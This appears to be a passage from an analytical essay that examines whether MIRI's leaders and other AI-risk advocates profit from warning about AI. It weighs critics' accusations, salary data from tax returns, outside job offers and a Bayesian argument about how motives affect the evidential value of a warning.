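Removing the estimate would not remove the pessimism that led researchers to choose their subject. Reviewers could deal with this by answering two questions separately, much as Larks did: how likely the work is to help if ordinary safety methods fail, and how likely those methods are to fail. Their answers would show that Ann disagrees with Ben only about the risk and with Chloe only about the research.

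Hiding who wrote a proposal would be harder, because so few people work on Agent Foundations that a specialist could probably guess. Funders also have good reason to want to know an applicant's track record, so blind review would be more useful for studying how they make decisions than for choosing which proposals to fund.

None of the seven statements describes a test like this. Open Philanthropy came closest in 2016, when it asked outside academics only about quality. It kept the reviewers' names secret but did not hide who wrote the work. The journal acceptance that Toner cited is similarly useful because philosophers could judge a paper on decision theory without deciding whether AI was likely to kill anyone.

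## Do the people who sound the alarm profit from it?

MIRI's leaders earn good salaries, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's tripled in 2023, the year he first called for a worldwide halt to AI development. But Nate Soares has probably earned far less than he could have at an AI company, and neither man seems to have made money from their book.

### The accusation

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen compared people who warn about AI to the supporters of Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Economists divide such supporters into "Baptists", who sincerely wanted the ban, and "bootleggers", who made money selling illegal alcohol. Andreessen argued that anyone who receives a salary or grants "to foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger. The pages he linked to included ProPublica's collection of MIRI's tax returns.

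A bootlegger profits once a ban on alcohol is in force, and a large AI company might profit in the same way if regulation kept out its competitors. MIRI's staff would gain nothing similar from a halt to AI development, and might find it harder to raise money afterward. Any profit they make would have to come from people's fear of AI.

Andreessen's evidence was thin. He also linked to a Stanford University report, but the writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, objected that the report was written by people who already worked at Stanford and had found many benefits in AI as well as some dangers. MIRI's tax returns gave Andreessen little support either. Yudkowsky earned $188,233 in 2022, the last full year before the essay.

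David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made a broader accusation in November 2025. Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that rich donors had supported with $1 billion. Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of organizations concerned with AI risk and traced much of their money to a few people, including Moskovitz, Tallinn and Buterin. He also cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% of Americans.

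The poll is weak evidence that donors changed American opinion, because the two countries differ in many other ways. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job losses, while the donors worry about extinction. The $1 billion covers research on AI risk as well as public warnings. All of MIRI's contributions from 2010 to 2024 equal about 6% of that amount.

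By August 2026 Sacks was accusing AI companies of running fear campaigns to win rules that would protect them from competition, according to Shortform's podcast summary *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026). Such campaigns would be closer to what bootleggers did, but the accusation hardly applies to MIRI, which wants governments to stop those companies' most important projects.

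Some people earn money by spreading the message. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that safety groups were recruiting video creators, and that ControlAI had paid for at least two videos. One got 1.6 million views and the other, an episode of the science show SciShow, got 1.8 million. The videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel got a total of just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. The creators may have profited, but ControlAI had to pay to reach a large audience because its own videos did not attract one.

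Journalists can also get grants to cover AI. Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* argues that Tarbell, which makes such grants, influences the news by choosing which story ideas to fund, even if it never edits an article. This is a reasonable concern about any funder of journalism, though it does not show that the reporters' claims are wrong.

A more careful version of the accusation came up on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2026, in a discussion of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). The essay argued that Yudkowsky and Soares's book made no testable predictions. One reader distrusted the essay because its authors run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all economically valuable work. Yarrow Bouchard replied that the same suspicion applied to MIRI. If Yudkowsky and Soares announced that the risk of extinction was very low, Bouchard argued,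 donations would probably stop and both would lose their jobs. Bouchard also thought that their experience was of little use elsewhere, which would give them a strong reason not to change their minds.

Bouchard did not claim that either man was insincere, and made the argument to show how easily people can accuse their opponents of bias. But the argument applies even if everyone at MIRI is honest, because an organization that exists to warn people will tend to keep staff who believe the warning.

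### What MIRI pays its staff

The table gives pay in dollars, without benefits, from the tax returns that ProPublica collects. Malo Bourgon is MIRI's chief executive.

| Year | Yudkowsky | Soares | Bourgon | Highest-paid other employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 125,000 | 70,000 | 79,411 | None listed |
| 2019 | 147,697 | 128,290 | 98,138 | 428,513 (Edward Kmett) |
| 2021 | 166,490 | 129,916 | 108,186 | 599,902 (Edward Kmett) |
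| 2022 | 188,233 | 166,575 | 146,510 | 277,830 (Scott Worley) |
| 2023 | 573,477 | 206,615 | 149,883 | 239,954 (Benya Fallenstein) |
| 2024 | 599,970 | 236,614 | 241,531 | 296,735 (Scott Garrabrant) |

Yudkowsky earned $1.17 million in 2023 and 2024 combined, almost as much as the $1.24 million he earned in the previous nine years. His pay rose as his warnings grew louder, which supports the claim that sounding the alarm is profitable. But in 2024, MIRI paid him slightly more than it recorded in contributions from all its donors, so it was not passing on a surge in donations. It used savings to cover the difference between its income and its spending.

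MIRI had also paid an employee about $600,000 before it began warning the public. Kmett, a well-known programmer whom it hired in 2018, earned $599,902 in 2021, $68 less than Yudkowsky earned in 2024. MIRI's work was then mainly research, so it was evidently willing to pay that much for technical skill. Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the organization, earned 28% as much as Kmett in 2021. His later raise could have rewarded his public role or made up for years of low pay.

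There is little sign that MIRI pays its other staff more for raising an alarm. Robert Bensinger, a communications manager, earned about $160,000 in both 2023 and 2024. Duncan Sabien, who later answered skeptical donors' questions, earned less than 6% more in 2024 than in 2022, an increase smaller than inflation. Fallenstein, a researcher, earned $3,333 more than Soares in 2024. Soares's pay had more than doubled between 2017 and 2022, before the campaign began.

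MIRI's total spending on executive compensation and other salaries grew by 22% between 2022 and 2024, from $3.54 million to $4.31 million. More than half of that increase went to Yudkowsky. A critic could easily misread the returns, because the "executive compensation" line grew nearly sixfold, from $536,744 to $3.13 million. But other salaries fell by $1.6 million in 2024 alone, so MIRI had probably moved many employees from one category to the other.

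### The dispute over Yudkowsky's raise

MIRI does not appear to have explained the raise publicly. In the forum discussion, Michael Dickens suggested that a donor had requested it so that Yudkowsky could say AI risk was "actually" no big deal and close MIRI without getting into financial trouble.

Yudkowsky replied on February 2, 2026, that a donor had given him a one-time gift of cryptocurrency that did not go through MIRI. He understood that it was partly meant to give him enough savings to speak freely or change his mind, after years of not earning much. Dickens then corrected his comment, since the gift was separate from the salary. Yudkowsky did not say how large the gift was or why his salary had risen.

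Yudkowsky probably would not have received this gift if he had not been a prominent voice on AI, so he did profit from his position. But the money also reduces his need to defend MIRI's views to keep his salary.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that he had already changed MIRI's public mission twice. In 2001 he told its main backer, who had been paying for an attempt to build advanced AI, that making such AI safe might be a problem. In the early 2020s he announced that safety research would not be finished in time. He concluded that he would probably keep his job if he changed his mind again. But both changes made his message more alarming, so they are poor evidence of what donors would do if he decided the danger was small.

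Thomas Kwa, a former MIRI intern, thought some donors would stay even then. Yudkowsky could turn to a less urgent problem, such as making sure AI respects human rights in the distant future, and people who shared his general outlook might pay for it.

Yudkowsky chaired MIRI's board in 2023 and 2024, so donors might reasonably want to know who approved his raise and which salaries they compared it with. Two other board members, Edwin Evans and Blake Borgeson, have each given MIRI more than $500,000, so they had a personal reason to care how it spent its money.

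### What they could earn elsewhere

Kwa wrote that OpenAI was offering a starting salary of $310,000 to $460,000 for a researcher on its Preparedness team, which works on severe risks from AI. He guessed that shares would add another $500,000 a year. METR, a nonprofit, was offering up to $450,000 for a senior researcher.

By Kwa's figures, the OpenAI researcher would make $810,000 to $960,000 a year. Yudkowsky earned 62–74% of that in 2024, and Soares earned 25–29%. MIRI paid Soares $1.3 million in total from 2015 to 2024, which the OpenAI researcher could make in about a year and a half.

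OpenAI might not have hired Soares, but he had worked as a software engineer at Microsoft and Google, so his skills were valuable outside MIRI. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher whose warning drew attention in September 2026, earned about $150,000 at MIRI in 2022. Working there evidently did not prevent him from getting a job at a leading AI company.

Staff at those companies can also make a lot of money from shares. Pirate Wires (2026) reported that over 1,200 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement in July 2026 asking the White House to slow their companies down. Many of them were about to become very rich as the companies prepared to sell shares to the public. That money would come from building AI, and their shares might lose value if the government did what they asked.

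It is harder to estimate what Yudkowsky could earn elsewhere. Matthew Barnett, one of Mechanize's founders, guessed that Yudkowsky could easily find work unrelated to AI risk for $600,000 a year, and thought it very unlikely that money had much influence on his views. Barnett's opinion carries some weight because he is a critic of Yudkowsky and could have used the accusation against him. Another reader, Guy Raveh, doubted that Yudkowsky or Soares had gained skills from their work that other employers would want. Yudkowsky is best known for his warnings, so much of what he could earn as a writer or speaker also depends on them.

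A reader, David T, objected that MIRI's salaries look modest only next to those of AI companies. Kwa had said that as an "unproductive intern" he earned close to Soares's salary, which few charities could match. David T thought people with equally strong views about malaria or factory farming could expect much less. This is a good point, but it applies to everyone who works on AI. A person who would otherwise have worked for an ordinary charity may earn more at MIRI, while a software engineer probably earns less.

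The book does not seem to have made its authors richer. Soares and Yudkowsky wrote in *What are your incentives and conflicts of interest, as authors?* that they had spent their whole advance on publicity and that royalties go to MIRI to repay it for its staff's work. Their contract entitles them to a share of the profits once MIRI has recovered most of its costs. By MIRI's account, that had not happened by late 2025, so the authors had presumably received nothing. They do not appear to have disclosed the size of the advance or whether they charge for speaking.

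### Attention, ridicule and other costs

Yudkowsky has gained fame as well as money. The New York Times profile *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025) introduced him as Silicon Valley's version of a "doomsday preacher". In the comments on *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, one critic described him as deeply revered on LessWrong and complained that he had received a lot of attention despite his contempt for people who disagreed with him.

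Barnett thought social circles influence people's views on AI far more than money does. If so, Yudkowsky would have a strong reason to remain pessimistic even without a salary, because many of his admirers share his view and his reputation depends on it. Employees of AI companies face similar pressure from optimistic colleagues.

Yudkowsky's fame has also brought him ridicule. In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, Weiss-Blatt (2026) objected to a documentary that presented him alongside the AI scientist Fei-Fei Li, and she described him as the author of Harry Potter fan fiction. One reader of the forum discussion thought that accepting a $600,000 salary was unwise because it could damage his credibility with people who might otherwise support AI safety.

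Other people have risked more. All Global News, summarizing a TechCrunch report, described safety advocates who asked for anonymity because they feared repercussions after actions by Sacks and OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticize it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them.

### Why a motive does not settle the question

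Even if MIRI's leaders did warn people partly for money, that would not change how dangerous AI is. Andreessen accepted that questioning people's motives did not remove the need to answer their arguments. Soares and Yudkowsky made the same point, noting that a biased person saying it is raining does not make it sunny.

Motives still affect how much a warning should change a listener's mind. Imagine someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that a new technology is deadly, and then hears an expert warn that it is. An impartial expert would give that warning 90% of the time if the technology were deadly and 10% of the time if it were not. The listener should then raise the estimate to

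(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 69%.

Now suppose that the expert's salary depends on frightening people, so the chance of a warning is 95% if the technology is deadly and 80% if it is not. After a warning, the same calculation puts the chance that the technology is deadly at only 23%, close to the original 20%. The motive removes nearly all of the warning's value as evidence, but it gives no reason to go below 20%, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the technology must be safe.

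Whether the people who sound the alarm profit from it matters most for claims that outsiders have to take on trust. Anyone can examine MIRI's argument that training may give an AI the wrong goals. But its leaders' belief that extinction is more than 90% likely unless governments act rests largely on their own judgment, and outsiders could not check the research that MIRI kept private after 2018. A reader who suspects that MIRI's leaders profit from alarm has good reason to give that belief and the private research less weight.

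The same caution applies to optimists. Disconnect pointed out that Andreessen's optimistic predictions could raise the value of AI companies, in which his firm invests. Barnett acknowledged that he stood to gain far more from his views than Yudkowsky did from his, but said he had formed them before he had a company to promote.

Yudkowsky can make a similar defense. By 2022, he had been warning about AI for some twenty years. He published his bleakest essays that year, when three other MIRI employees earned more than he did. His raise came the following year, so it cannot have caused his pessimism, though it may have made him less willing to give it up.
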